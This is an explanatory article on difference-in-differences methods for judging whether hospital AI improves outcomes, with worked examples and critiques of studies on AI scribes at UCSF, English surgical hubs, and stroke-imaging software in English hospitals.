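In the first example of 200 hospitals, adopters' mortality was 10.8% and non-adopters' was 13.2%, although AI had no effect. Suppose these are the rates in the year before any hospital has AI. Over the next year, better treatment lowers mortality by half a percentage point everywhere, and AI lowers it by another point at the adopters.

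| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10.8% | 9.3% | −1.5 |
| Non-adopters | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 |
| Gap | −2.4 | −3.4 | −1.0 |

Comparing the two groups after adoption would give an estimated AI effect of 3.4 points, and comparing the adopters with their own past would give 1.5. Difference-in-differences gives the correct estimate, 1.0.

The selection-bias identity explains why. After adoption, the gap between the groups is the effect of AI plus selection bias. Before adoption nobody has AI, so the gap is selection bias alone. Subtracting one from the other gives

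estimate = effect on adopters + (selection bias after − selection bias before).

Difference-in-differences removes selection bias of any size, provided the bias doesn't change over time, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* Long-standing differences between hospitals in wealth, location and teaching status cancel out, as do differences in management quality if they are stable.

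Difference-in-differences does not remove differences between hospitals that grow over time. Suppose the adopters' wealth lets them hire more nurses every year, so that their mortality falls by 0.3 points a year more than other hospitals' with or without AI. A useless tool will then appear to cut mortality by 0.3 points in its first year, 0.6 by its second and 0.9 by its third. That pattern is easy to mistake for a tool whose benefits grow as staff learn to use it.

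Ryan, Burgess and Dimick (2015), in *Why We Should Not Be Indifferent to Specification Choices for Difference-in-Differences*, describe a case in which difference-in-differences changed the conclusion. In 2006, Medicare began to pay for weight-loss surgery only at designated "Centers of Excellence", and before-and-after studies found fewer complications afterward. But complications fell by a similar amount among commercially insured patients, whom the rule did not cover, so the rule probably didn't cause the improvement.

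### What parallel trends requires

The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without AI the two groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopters] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | non-adopters]

where Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are a hospital's outcomes without AI in the periods before and after adoption, and E means the average. The data give the right-hand side. They never give the left, because the adopters did have AI in the second period, so nobody can check the assumption directly.

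Zeldow and Hatfield (2021) emphasise in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* that confounding works differently in difference-in-differences than in a comparison at one point in time. A trait that makes adopters better by the same amount every year causes no bias, but even a fixed trait, such as hospital size, can cause bias if it affects how outcomes change. For example, if a pandemic raises mortality more at large hospitals and the rise then fades, large hospitals will improve faster during the recovery. If they are also the ones buying AI, the comparison will wrongly attribute that faster improvement to AI.

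Adding hospital size to the regression as an ordinary control doesn't help, because comparing each hospital with its own past already removes any constant effect of size. The analyst has to let the effect of size differ from year to year. Roth and colleagues warn that even this can give the wrong answer if AI helps some kinds of hospital more than others. They describe a safer approach that uses the non-adopters to estimate how hospitals of each type changed, then predicts from those estimates how each adopter would have changed without AI. This approach needs overlap, just as propensity matching does.

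Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose better treatment prevents a tenth of deaths everywhere, so mortality falls from 10% to 9% at adopters and from 14% to 12.6% at non-adopters. The estimate is −1.0 − (−1.4) = +0.4 percentage points, so an AI tool that does nothing appears to cause four extra deaths per thousand patients. In logarithms, which compare percentage changes, the estimate is zero. If treatment had instead lowered mortality by one percentage point everywhere, the estimate would have been zero in percentage points, but in logarithms AI would have appeared to cut deaths by about 3%. When the two groups start from different levels, an analyst should therefore have a reason for the choice of scale and be wary of a result that appears on only one.

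### Anticipation and spillover

The baseline must also be free of any effect of the AI. Hospitals often start preparing for a tool months before they switch it on. Suppose sepsis training in the three months before launch lowers mortality by 0.4 points and the launch lowers it by a further 0.6. An analyst who uses those three months as the baseline finds an effect of 0.6 points, though the whole programme lowered mortality by 1.0. Choosing a baseline from before the training began avoids this error. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* that some newer estimators let the analyst specify how early such effects might start.

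The adopters' AI must not affect the comparison hospitals, which is doubtful when both groups belong to the same hospital system. Suppose a system installs a sepsis alert in five of its ten hospitals. Doctors who work at several sites carry new habits with them, and all ten hospitals receive the protocol written for the alert. If the alert lowers mortality by 1 point at the five hospitals that have it and by 0.4 at the other five, the estimate is 0.6, which understates the effect at the adopters. Using hospitals outside the system avoids this problem, but they are less likely to have followed the same trend. Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. An adopter that attracts nurses away from its neighbours improves while they get worse, and the estimate counts both changes as benefits of the AI.

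### Why a flat pre-period is weak proof

Researchers usually defend parallel trends with an event-study plot. For each year (or month) before and after adoption, the plot shows the gap between adopters and non-adopters, minus the gap in the last period before adoption. If the points before adoption lie close to zero, the groups were moving together. The points after adoption show how quickly an effect appears and whether it lasts.

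Two groups that moved together before a treatment might have diverged even without it. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which boys and girls grow at about the same rate until around age 13, when boys have their bar mitzvahs and the heights diverge. An event-study plot would show a flat pre-period followed by a large apparent effect of bar mitzvahs on height. The same pattern could appear if a hospital appoints an energetic chief executive who then buys AI and reorganises the wards.

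The test for a pre-existing trend can easily miss one. Suppose the adopters' mortality was falling by 0.5 points a year relative to the non-adopters' before adoption, and each yearly estimate has a standard error of 0.5. With one earlier year to test, the drift would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time. The other 83% of the time, the analyst would report no significant difference in trends. If the drift continued, the analyst would then credit AI with reducing mortality by 0.5 points in the first year and 1.5 points by the third.

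*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) uses a simple case to illustrate how serious this is. Suppose the hospitals that adopt AI are drifting away from the others in a straight line, and AI has no real effect. The study has one period before adoption and one after, measured with equal precision. The drift is then the same size in both periods, so if the test detects it half the time, the study will also find a "significant" effect half the time, ten times the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow. The drift is easier to detect when there are many earlier periods, and the bias is larger when there are many later ones.

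To see whether this matters in practice, Roth looked for event-study plots in three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018. He found 70 papers but could use only 12, mostly because the others' data were unavailable. None of the 12 discussed how large a trend their data could rule out. Roth then simulated studies with the same precision, adding a drift that the usual test would detect half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the effect the paper had reported, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Because all 12 papers had passed peer review, they may include an unusually large share with tests too weak to find a problem. The simulations also assume a straight-line drift. Neither caveat does much to reduce the concern for a study with a few dozen hospitals.

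Passing the test can make the bias worse. Suppose again that the adopters' relative mortality is falling by 0.5 points a year. The plot looks perfectly flat only if chance hid the fall. For example, the adopters may have had an unlucky year just before they bought the AI, with mortality half a point too high. That year is the baseline, so when their luck returns to normal and the drift continues, mortality appears to fall by a full point, twice the bias from the drift alone. In Roth's simulations, passing the test added up to 103% to the bias in the first period after treatment and up to 48% to the bias in the average effect.

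One improvement is to assume a harmful drift unless the data rule it out, rather than assume parallel trends unless the data contradict them. With a standard error of 0.5, no study could show that the drift was below 0.2 points, so the study in the example would rightly fail this test.

Rambachan and Roth go further and calculate how wrong parallel trends would have to be to overturn a result. In the version that Roth and colleagues describe,

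|violation after adoption| ≤ M × |largest violation before adoption|

where the analyst chooses M. Suppose an estimate for the first year after adoption is that AI lowered mortality by 1.5 points, and the largest year-to-year change in the gap before adoption was 0.4 points. Setting M = 1 allows a violation as large as the worst one already seen, so the effect lies between 1.1 and 1.9 points. With M = 2 it lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and at M = 3.75 the range reaches zero. The real method also allows for sampling error in both numbers, so the result would fail at a smaller M. The range also widens for later years, because the two groups can drift further apart each year.

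Reporting the value of M at which a conclusion fails is more informative than reporting that a test was passed, but M has no correct value. M = 1 is reasonable if the years after adoption resemble the years before, but too generous to the result if a pandemic or merger came between the two periods. A single odd year can also determine how large a violation the rule allows. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the rule to allow an analyst to use the average of the earlier violations or give some periods more weight than others.

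### When hospitals adopt at different dates

So far, all the adopters have started at once. Real hospitals start in different years, and analysts have usually dealt with this by fitting a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y = hospital effect + year effect + b·A + error

where Y is a hospital's outcome in a given year and A is 1 in the years when it has AI. The hospital effect absorbs permanent differences and the year effect absorbs the secular trend. With two groups and two periods, b equals the difference-in-differences estimate. With staggered adoption it can be badly wrong, even if parallel trends holds exactly.

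Suppose one hospital starts using AI in year 1 and another in year 2. AI saves one extra patient per hundred in a hospital's first year of use and three in its second, and nothing else changes.

| Patients saved by AI, per hundred | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late adopter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between years 0 and 1, the early adopter gains 1 and the late adopter, which has no AI yet, gains 0. The estimate is 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. Between years 1 and 2, the late adopter starts using AI and gains 1, while the early adopter gains 2 as its benefit grows from 1 to 3. If the early adopter serves as the control, which econometricians call a "forbidden comparison", the estimate is 1 − 2 = −1, so a tool that helped both hospitals appears to harm the late adopter.

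The regression averages the correct estimate and the forbidden one. Here it gives b = 0, although AI helped in every hospital-year in which it was in use, by an average of 1.67 patients per hundred. Written out by hospital-year, the calculation is

b = (1 × 1) − (½ × 3) + (½ × 1) = 0.

The early adopter's second-year gain of 3 has a negative weight in the estimate, so a larger gain would have made the estimate negative. Roth and colleagues show that negative weights tend to fall on early adopters in the late years of a study. Adding a third hospital that never adopts raises the estimate to 1, because the weight on the second-year gain becomes zero. A larger second-year gain then no longer lowers the estimate, but the estimate still leaves out the tool's largest benefit.

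The regression can be wrong when AI's effect differs between hospitals or changes over time. It would have been right if AI had saved one patient per hundred at every hospital, every year from the start. A constant effect seems unlikely, since staff need time to learn a tool and hospitals that adopt early may be better at using it.

Callaway and Sant'Anna's solution, which Roth and colleagues set out, is to estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year, using only hospitals without AI as controls. For hospitals that adopted in year g, the effect in year t is

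For hospitals that adopt AI in year g, the estimated effect in year t, ATT(g, t), is their average change in the outcome from year g − 1 to year t minus the average change over the same years among hospitals that have not adopted by year t.

With the third hospital as a control, the early adopter's effects are 1 in year 1 and 3 in year 2, and the late adopter's effect is 1 in year 2. The analyst then chooses how to average them. Averaging by time since adoption gives 1 for the first year of use and 3 for the second, which a hospital planning a purchase would want to know.

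The controls can be hospitals that never adopt AI or all hospitals that have not adopted it yet. Future adopters are often the better choice because they are more like current adopters. In 2024, for example, hospitals that already used generative AI could be compared with those that planned to start within a year. However, hospitals about to adopt may already be training staff.

Difference-in-differences cannot separate cause from selection once almost every hospital has adopted AI. Without the third hospital in the example, no hospital is without AI in year 2, so neither the early adopter's second-year effect nor the late adopter's first-year effect can be estimated. The two-way regression would still produce an estimate, but it would come from the forbidden comparison. RWJBarnabas faces this limit with its deterioration index. A comparison inside the system would cover only the four pilot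 hospitals for less than a year, and there would be no controls after the system-wide launch in March 2024.

Some controls remain nationally, but the few large hospitals still without predictive AI in 2024 may be unusual in ways that put their outcomes on a different trend. Analysts also have to drop hospitals that already had AI when the data begin, because they have no pre-adoption data. If the data began in 2023, that would exclude 81% of hospitals in health systems.

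The newer estimators can also perform poorly when a few health systems decide whether many hospitals adopt AI. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues compared four of them in simulations modelled on a payment scheme in Hawaii, which groups of doctors joined between 2016 and 2019. All four tended to do poorly with few groups and improved as the number rose.

### Matching before taking differences

If adopters and non-adopters were on different trends, one remedy is to match each adopter with a non-adopter that had similar past results, then compare their changes. This works in some situations but creates bias in others.

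Matching helps when hospitals adopt AI because of their recent results. Suppose hospitals all have a true average mortality of 12%, with the reliability of 0.6 used earlier, and those with a bad year at 16% buy an AI tool that does nothing. Their mortality falls to 14.4% the next year through regression to the mean, while the other hospitals stay at about 12%. Without matching, difference-in-differences estimates that the tool cut mortality by 1.6 points. If the analyst matches each adopter with a non-adopter that also had a 16% year, both fall to 14.4%, and the estimate is zero.

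Now suppose that the adopters are lastingly better hospitals, with a true mortality of 10%, while non-adopters' is 14%. Neither group is changing and the tool again does nothing, so the unmatched estimate is zero, as it should be. To match adopters at 10%, the analyst has to find non-adopters that also recorded 10%, and most of those were having a lucky year. Their expected mortality the next year is

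14 + 0.6 × (10 − 14) = 11.6%.

The adopters stay at 10% while their matched controls get worse by 1.6 points, so the useless tool appears to prevent 1.6 deaths per hundred patients. Matching has created a bias exactly as large as the one it removed in the previous case. Daw and Hatfield demonstrated this problem in simulations, and Roth and colleagues cite their result as a reason for caution. The bias is smaller when the matching variable is less affected by chance. Matching on a three-year average, with a reliability of 0.82, would leave a bias of about 0.7 points.

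Ryan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They took real quality scores for 3,192 US hospitals, invented a policy that began in 2007, and added an effect of known size (or none) to the scores of the hospitals they assigned to it. When the assignment was random, matching on past scores made the estimates very slightly less accurate. When hospitals with higher scores, or with faster-improving scores, were more likely to be assigned, matching made the estimates much more accurate.

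The two results are compatible. In Daw and Hatfield's problem case, the groups have different levels but the same trend, so there is nothing for matching to fix. Ryan and colleagues used real scores, and a hospital's starting score may affect how much it later improves. For example, a hospital that already gives 95% of patients the recommended care can't improve by ten points, but one at 70% can. High and low scorers would then have different trends for lasting reasons, and matching hospitals with similar scores corrects for this. In an explainer on the debate, Garrido similarly argues that matching can help if adoption depended on past results, but can do harm if the adopters and the controls come from different populations, such as a convenience sample of hospitals and everyone else.

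*Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) concludes that checking a matched sample for parallel trends does not reliably distinguish successful matching from unsuccessful matching. Matching on past outcomes makes the pre-period look alike either way. The paper recommends reporting both the matched and unmatched estimates and looking closely at what happens around the start date. If the matched controls suddenly worsen then, even though nothing happened to them, that is a sign of regression to the mean.

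### AI scribes at a Californian academic centre

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) applied difference-in-differences to physicians rather than hospitals. The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) offered AI scribes to 2,018 physicians, who decided whether and when to use one. The offer began in August 2023, with a broad rollout from March 2024. The analysis included 698 adopters and 867 non-adopters and covered outpatient visits from January 2023 to April 2025.

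The main outcome was relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare assigns to each service to set its price. Relative to non-adopters, adopters gained 1.81 RVUs a week (95% interval 0.86 to 2.75) and 0.80 visits a week (0.05 to 1.56). They also gained 0.04 RVUs per visit, and insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Holmgren and colleagues value the RVU gain at $3,044 a year per physician, which matches Medicare's 2025 price per RVU only if the gain holds for all 52 weeks. If it applies only to weeks in clinic, a physician who works 44 weeks would bring in about $2,600 more a year. Neither figure deducts the cost of the scribe.

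Comparing each physician with their own past removes the stable differences that worried readers of the Chicago scribe study, such as a lasting habit of working fast. It does not remove the effect of other changes that coincide with adoption. A physician who is about to take on more clinic sessions has good reason to sign up for a scribe that month, and the extra visits would then look like an effect of the scribe. The event-study estimates before adoption were near zero, but they would also be near zero if physicians adopted scribes just as their workload rose. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge possible self-selection among early adopters and call for randomised or natural experiments.

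Some features of the analysis probably make the scribe look less useful than it was. The study used two-way fixed effects, which partly relies on early adopters as controls for late ones. Because the gain in RVUs grew over time, these "forbidden comparisons" would pull the estimate down, though probably not by much, since more than half of the physicians never adopted. They can also distort the pre-adoption points on the event-study plot. The regression adjusted for visit length and for whether the physician billed by time. A scribe could change both, so adjusting for them may remove part of its effect.

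Spillover could work in the other direction. The 0.80 extra visits may be new appointments, or visits that would otherwise have gone to a colleague. If all the adopters had started at once and each had taken 0.44 visits a week from the non-adopters, each non-adopter would have lost about 0.36. The gap would be 0.80 even though the clinic had no extra visits in total. Comparing each department's total visits before and after the rollout would help to tell new visits from shifted ones.

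### Does past performance predict adoption?

Studies of hospital AI could copy checks from a study of English surgical hubs, which are facilities reserved for planned operations such as hip replacements and cataract surgery so that emergencies do not disrupt them. *High-Volume, Low-Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (Anteneh, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 hospitals that opened hubs between April 2020 and March 2024 with 61 that never did, using monthly data from April 2014. It measured productivity as the value of these planned operations per pound of senior doctors' pay, and estimated that hubs raised it by £0.47, or 14.5%. Hubs came with government money for buildings and equipment, so the estimate includes the effect of that funding.

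Anteneh and colleagues tested whether a hospital's productivity before 2020, in level and in trend, predicted what it did later. Their first model predicts which of the 101 hospitals ever opened a hub. Neither the level nor the trend was a significant predictor (joint p = 0.28), but hospital size was. A hospital whose number of senior doctors was one standard deviation higher was about 23 percentage points more likely to open a hub.

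The other model covers the 40 adopters and predicts how soon they opened a hub. Hospitals with higher productivity opened theirs later, so the programme did not favour hospitals that were already doing well. Difference-in-differences removes permanent differences in level but not differences in trend, and the trend was not a significant predictor of timing either.

With only 40 hospitals, though, that is weak reassurance, for the same reason that a flat pre-period is. A hospital whose productivity had been rising one standard deviation faster opened a hub at an estimated 1.6 times the rate. The standard error implies a margin of error from about 0.9 to 3.0, so the data are compatible with improving hospitals being much quicker to open hubs.

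The researchers also pretended that each hub had opened six or nine months earlier and looked for an effect in the months before the real opening. They found none (−0.05 and −0.07), which is evidence against both anticipation and a sudden improvement that was already under way.

The differences between the groups were compatible with parallel trends over the 12 months before opening (p = 0.45), but the joint test over the whole period back to 2014 rejected parallel trends at the 1% level. Anteneh and colleagues suggest that such tests reject too often when they cover many months and that the pandemic added noise, but they concede that these arguments don't settle the matter. They therefore calculated Rambachan and Roth's bounds for the first 13 months. The result is no longer statistically significant once the bounds allow a violation about 6% as large as the worst one before opening (M ≈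 0.06).

This result looks devastating partly because the data are monthly. The permitted drift builds up each month, so M = 0.06 allows a gap of 0.78 times the worst monthly violation by the thirteenth month, and about 0.42 times on average over the whole window. A single unusual month during the pandemic could also have determined that worst violation. Even so, the finding is more fragile than its headline figure of 14.5% suggests.

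The choice of estimator matters too. The main analysis uses an imputation estimator, which fits hospital and month effects only to data from months when a hospital had no hub. It then predicts what each adopter's productivity would have been without a hub and subtracts that prediction from the actual figure. The table gives the estimated effects in pounds, with standard errors in brackets.

| Estimator | All months after opening | First 13 months |
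|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.47 (0.16) | 0.35 (0.14) |
| Two-way fixed effects | 0.43 (0.19) | 0.34 (0.17) |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.18 (0.18) | 0.35 (0.22) |

In the first 13 months the three methods give similar estimates, so forbidden comparisons do not seem to be a serious problem here. Over the full period, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gives an estimate less than half as large as the others. It measures each change from the month before opening, whereas imputation uses the whole history. Imputation is more precise but assumes parallel trends over all those years. Only the earliest hubs contribute to the longest follow-up. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gain of about £0.35 in the first year than for the larger long-run figure.

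### Could researchers do this for hospital AI?

None of the national studies of US hospitals' AI use described so far uses difference-in-differences, though others may. The evaluation of stroke software in England, which the next section covers, comes closer because it includes hospitals without the software.

Poor records of when hospitals adopted AI are one obstacle. The AHA surveys don't record start dates, so a tool first reported in 2024 could have started at any point in the preceding year, and some data treated as pre-adoption may come from after the tool was in use. The questions also change, as they did for generative AI between 2024 and 2025, so an analyst who took the answers at face value would mistake a change in the questions for adoption at many hospitals. A hospital that skips a year's survey has no known adoption date.

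Software companies and health systems have better information because they know the day each hospital switched a tool on. A system that plans to introduce an alert across forty hospitals could record each launch date and the reason for its timing, then check whether earlier mortality predicts the order. It would also have to leave enough time between the first launch and the last. If the tool takes a year to show its full benefit and the rollout takes six months, no hospitals without the tool will remain as controls when its full effect on the death rate appears.

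## Did stroke-imaging AI double clot-removal rates in English hospitals?

Clot removal, or thrombectomy, suits only patients with a blockage in a large artery. A specialist threads a device through an artery to the brain and pulls out the clot. Nearly three-quarters of stroke patients in England go first to their nearest hospital, which can usually give clot-dissolving drugs (thrombolysis) but has to transfer anyone who needs a thrombectomy. Doctors there often have to spot the blockage without a neuroradiologist's help. The Brainomix software used at the Royal Berkshire and in Sweden marks blocked arteries and early brain damage for them.

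*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, is the largest evaluation of this software so far. Published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, it uses the national stroke audit to follow all 107 English hospitals that admit acute stroke patients. Twenty-six of them, in four regional networks, received the software for the evaluation, and the other 81 were the comparison group. The main analysis compares January 2019 to February 2020, when none of the 26 had the software, with January 2022 to February 2023, when all of them did.

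### The doubling

The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at the 26 hospitals. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* announced that rates had doubled at the participating hospitals, which is correct as a before-and-after comparison.

The paper's patient counts for thrombectomy contain a misprint. It reports rates of 2.3% and 4.6%, but gives the counts as 376 of 15,969 patients and 751 of 15,428, which work out at 2.4% and 4.9%. The denominators appear to count only the patients who did not have a thrombectomy. Adding the treated patients gives totals of 16,345 and 16,179, which match the totals the paper uses for thrombolysis and produce the reported rates.

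Thrombectomy services were expanding during these years with or without AI. According to Barts Health's *Mechanical thrombectomy service goes 24/7*, the Royal London Hospital extended its daytime service to 24 hours in November 2020, between the study's two periods. Two of the study's authors work there, but the paper does not list the 26 hospitals, so the Royal London could be in either group. Longer hours can substantially increase the number of thrombectomies. North Bristol NHS Trust reported that Southmead Hospital did 340 in the year after it started offering them 24 hours a day, compared with about 200 a year before.

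### Points or ratios?

The comparison hospitals show how much of the rise might have happened anyway.

| Thrombectomy rate | 26 hospitals given the software | 81 comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to February 2020 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| January 2022 to February 2023 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Change in percentage points | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If the thrombectomy rate at the 26 hospitals would otherwise have risen by as many percentage points as the rate at the others, the extra gain is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3 points. If it would have risen by the same proportion, it would have reached 2.3 × (2.6 / 1.6), or about 3.7%, without the software, and the extra gain is 0.9 points. The 26 hospitals treated roughly 16,000 stroke patients in the second period, so the doubling amounts to about 380 additional thrombectomies. About 210 of these could be due to the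 software under the first assumption, and about 140 under the second.

The ratio seems the better guide here. When a thrombectomy centre opens for longer, or guidelines make more patients eligible, a network that already refers many patients probably gains more procedures than one that refers few. Growth of 70%, as at Southmead, would mean more extra patients at a busier centre. But ratios can also mislead, because a hospital starting from a very low rate can grow by a large percentage just by catching up. If the comparison hospitals were catching up, their 62.5% growth in the paper is too much to expect of the 26.

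Nagaratnam and colleagues used logistic regression, which compares odds. When a treatment is uncommon, its odds are close to the proportion of patients who receive it. They found that the odds of thrombectomy grew by a factor 1.24 times as large at the 26 hospitals as elsewhere (95% interval 1.08 to 1.43). That corresponds to an extra gain of about 0.9 percentage points (range 0.3 to 1.4).

The regression also gives an odds ratio of 1.46 for the 26 hospitals compared with the others. In a model of this form, that ratio describes the first period, when none of the 26 had the software, so it reflects selection bias rather than an effect of the AI.

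Earlier announcements reported different figures. Brainomix (2023) stated that the hospitals with its software started at the national average and reached 5.7%, against 3.6% nationally. NeuroNews' *Brainomix announces increased thrombectomy rates at UK centres using its AI software* (2024) reported rises of 115% and 65%, with five networks instead of four and 73 comparison hospitals instead of 81. Interim figures often change, but here the starting gap also changed, and the size of the estimated effect depends on that gap.

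### Comparison hospitals that also bought AI

The number of comparison hospitals using stroke-imaging AI, from Brainomix or a competitor, rose from five of 81 (6%) at the end of the first period to 56 (69%) at the end of the second. NHS England called the comparison group "hospitals not using the technology".

A comparison group that takes up the treatment is contaminated, and difference-in-differences then measures only the effect of the *extra* exposure. If AI helps equally wherever it is installed,

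estimate = effect of AI × (rise in AI use among adopters − rise in AI use among comparison hospitals).

In England the bracket is 100 − (69 − 6) = 37 percentage points. Software that raised the thrombectomy rate by one point at every hospital using it would produce an estimate of only 0.37 points. Nagaratnam and colleagues defend their study by suggesting that AI may explain some of the rise at the comparison hospitals.

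Contamination can hide a real effect, but correcting for it by division gives implausible results. Dividing 1.3 points by 0.37 gives an effect of about 3.5 points. The 26 hospitals gained only 2.3 points in total, so without AI their rate would have had to fall by more than a point while thrombectomy centres around the country were extending their hours. The correction is more plausible on the odds scale, where AI would have multiplied the odds of thrombectomy by about 1.8 and everything else that changed over three years would have raised them by only about 15%. That is possible, but 15% is a small combined effect for longer hours, new staff and wider eligibility.

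The 69% was also measured at the end of the period. Some of those hospitals may have installed the software only in the last few months. If so, the comparison group was less contaminated than calculated. A cleaner analysis would use each hospital's start date and compare the 26 with the 25 hospitals that still had no AI at the end, although those 25 may be unusual in other ways.

### Chosen networks

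Hospitals were not randomly assigned to use the software. The evaluators chose them to represent a range of rural and urban networks, and a network willing to take part may already have been planning to improve its thrombectomy service.

Oxford is the best-documented case. Oxford University Hospitals' *Oxford Stroke Unit among first in England to hit key target* (2023) reported that thrombectomies across its region rose from 37 in 2019 to 186 in 2022. The Oxford unit took part in the AI evaluation, but it was also the hub of a thrombectomy network set up in 2020 with hospitals in Reading, Aylesbury, Swindon and elsewhere. Oxford University Hospitals' *29 October 2022 is World Stroke Day* (2022) reported that by October 2022, in the middle of the "after" period, the unit was running an extended-hours service seven days a week.

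The 26 hospitals' totals of 376 and 751 thrombectomies cover 14 months each, or about 320 and 640 a year. If those totals include all the Oxford region's patients, the region supplied nearly half of the increase. The remaining hospitals would then have gone from about 285 a year to about 460, a rise of roughly 60%, which is about the same as the comparison group's.

This doesn't show that the software did nothing. Some of the region's hospitals may not have been among the 26, and removing the fastest-growing network is bound to lower the average. The changes in Oxford also included the software. But much of the extra gain may have come from a place that rebuilt its whole referral pathway at the same time.

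The reported interval does not account for this kind of local change. It can be reproduced exactly from the raw patient counts, so the calculation treats more than 200,000 patients as independent. But when one centre extends its hours, the rate changes at every hospital that refers patients to it, and the software went to only four networks. The interval would include "no difference" if this clustering multiplied the variance of the estimate by about 2.4, which is plausible when rates change across whole networks at once.

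Difference-in-differences requires the pandemic, which began between the two periods, to have affected both groups by the same amount. Nagaratnam and colleagues argue that it would have affected both groups, and it did, but its effects on ambulances and staffing may well have varied between regions. Their regression also compares two 14-month blocks rather than following the monthly rates, so it cannot show whether the groups were already diverging before the software arrived.

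### Which patients did doctors use the AI for?

Since July 2021 the stroke audit has recorded whether doctors used AI to interpret each patient's scan. Nagaratnam and colleagues used these records for a second comparison, within the 26 hospitals, of patients admitted from January 2022 onwards with an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). Of the 15,377 patients whose doctors used the AI, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the 13,293 whose doctors did not.

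Both groups attended the same hospitals, so longer opening hours cannot easily explain the gap, but doctors' choices about when to use the software could. Patients in the AI group had more severe strokes on average and had been less disabled beforehand, and both of these make thrombectomy more likely. The researchers had no data on why doctors didn't use the software for some patients, but they suggest that in some hospitals a doctor had to send it the scan manually. A doctor would have more reason to do that for a patient with a suspected large clot than for one with a numb hand who arrived a day late.

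Small differences in how often doctors use the software for different patients are enough to produce the whole gap, even if the software has no effect. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients look like strong candidates for thrombectomy, and 40% of them have one, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. If doctors use the software for 70% of the strong candidates and 52% of the rest, 327 of 5,380 patients (6.1%) in the AI group have a thrombectomy, compared with 163 of 4,620 (3.5%) in the other group.

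There may also be reverse causation, because the software is used to send images to the thrombectomy centre. In their earlier study of the Royal Berkshire, Nagaratnam and colleagues noted that the software processed every stroke scan automatically, that clinicians chose whether to use its output, and that referrals to the centre used the shared images. If a doctor opens the app because a patient is being referred, the referral causes the recorded AI use. Among patients transferred for thrombectomy with recorded transfer times, 72% had AI use recorded, compared with 54% of all patients.

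The adjusted odds ratio was 2.34 at local hospitals and 1.28 at thrombectomy centres, and Nagaratnam and colleagues conclude that the software helps most where specialists are scarce. That is plausible, but local hospitals are also the ones that need to send images elsewhere, so easier image sharing may explain some of the difference.

### What adjustment removed

The raw odds ratio for thrombectomy with AI compared with no AI is about 1.79. Regression adjustment for age, sex, stroke severity, earlier disability, time of arrival, hospital and thrombolysis lowered it to 1.57 (1.33 to 1.86). Propensity score weighting lowered it to 1.29 (1.05 to 1.58). Part of the drop from 1.57 to 1.29 may be technical, because an odds ratio averaged over all patients is usually closer to 1 than one that compares similar patients. Even so, both methods lowered the estimate, and adjusting for characteristics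 that nobody recorded could lower it further.

Controlling for thrombolysis is questionable. Patients in the AI group were about twice as likely to receive it (17.7% against 9.0%). If the software leads doctors to give more thrombolysis, which makes them more likely to refer a patient, then thrombolysis is a mediator and should not be controlled for. But if doctors both give thrombolysis to and use the AI for patients who arrive early with clear symptoms, then thrombolysis is a proxy for an unmeasured confounder, and leaving it out would inflate the estimate. Both could easily be true, so it would help to see the result with and without this control.

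The thrombolysis figures are more useful as a check on the patient-level method. After adjustment, AI use was associated with about twice the odds of thrombolysis (odds ratio 1.99). If the software had caused this, the rate at the 26 hospitals should have risen sharply, but it fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, while the rate at the comparison hospitals fell from 10.0% to 9.2%. For the software to have doubled the odds, the rate at the 26 hospitals would have had to drop to about 9% without it, for no obvious reason. A much more likely explanation is that doctors used the AI for patients they were already inclined to treat. The thrombectomy regression used the same kind of data and the same controls, so it probably has some of the same bias.

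Thrombectomy is uncommon enough that the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so the formula given earlier can be applied to it. The E-value is about 1.9 for the estimate of 1.29 and about 1.3 for its lower limit of 1.05.

The regression did not include whether a patient had a blocked large artery, which is an obvious candidate for a hidden confounder. Hardly anyone has a thrombectomy without such a blockage, so blockages would need to be only 1.29 times as common in the AI group to account for the whole estimate. Oxford AHSN (2022), the regional health innovation body that led the evaluation, put them at 24% to 46% of ischaemic strokes. Among patients with the same recorded severity, rates of 31% in the AI group and 24% in the comparison group would be enough.

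### Time and recovery

Among 747 transferred patients, the median stay at the local hospital was 128 minutes with AI and 192 without. Some patients without AI may have been delayed for other reasons, such as a stroke that nobody recognised at first. Karlsson and colleagues noted this risk of selection bias when they compared their Swedish results with the English ones. In Sweden, where the comparison did not depend on which patients doctors used the software for, the time from scan to procedure fell by 21 minutes for patients from local hospitals. The two studies timed different parts of the journey, but the Swedish figure is probably closer to the software's effect.

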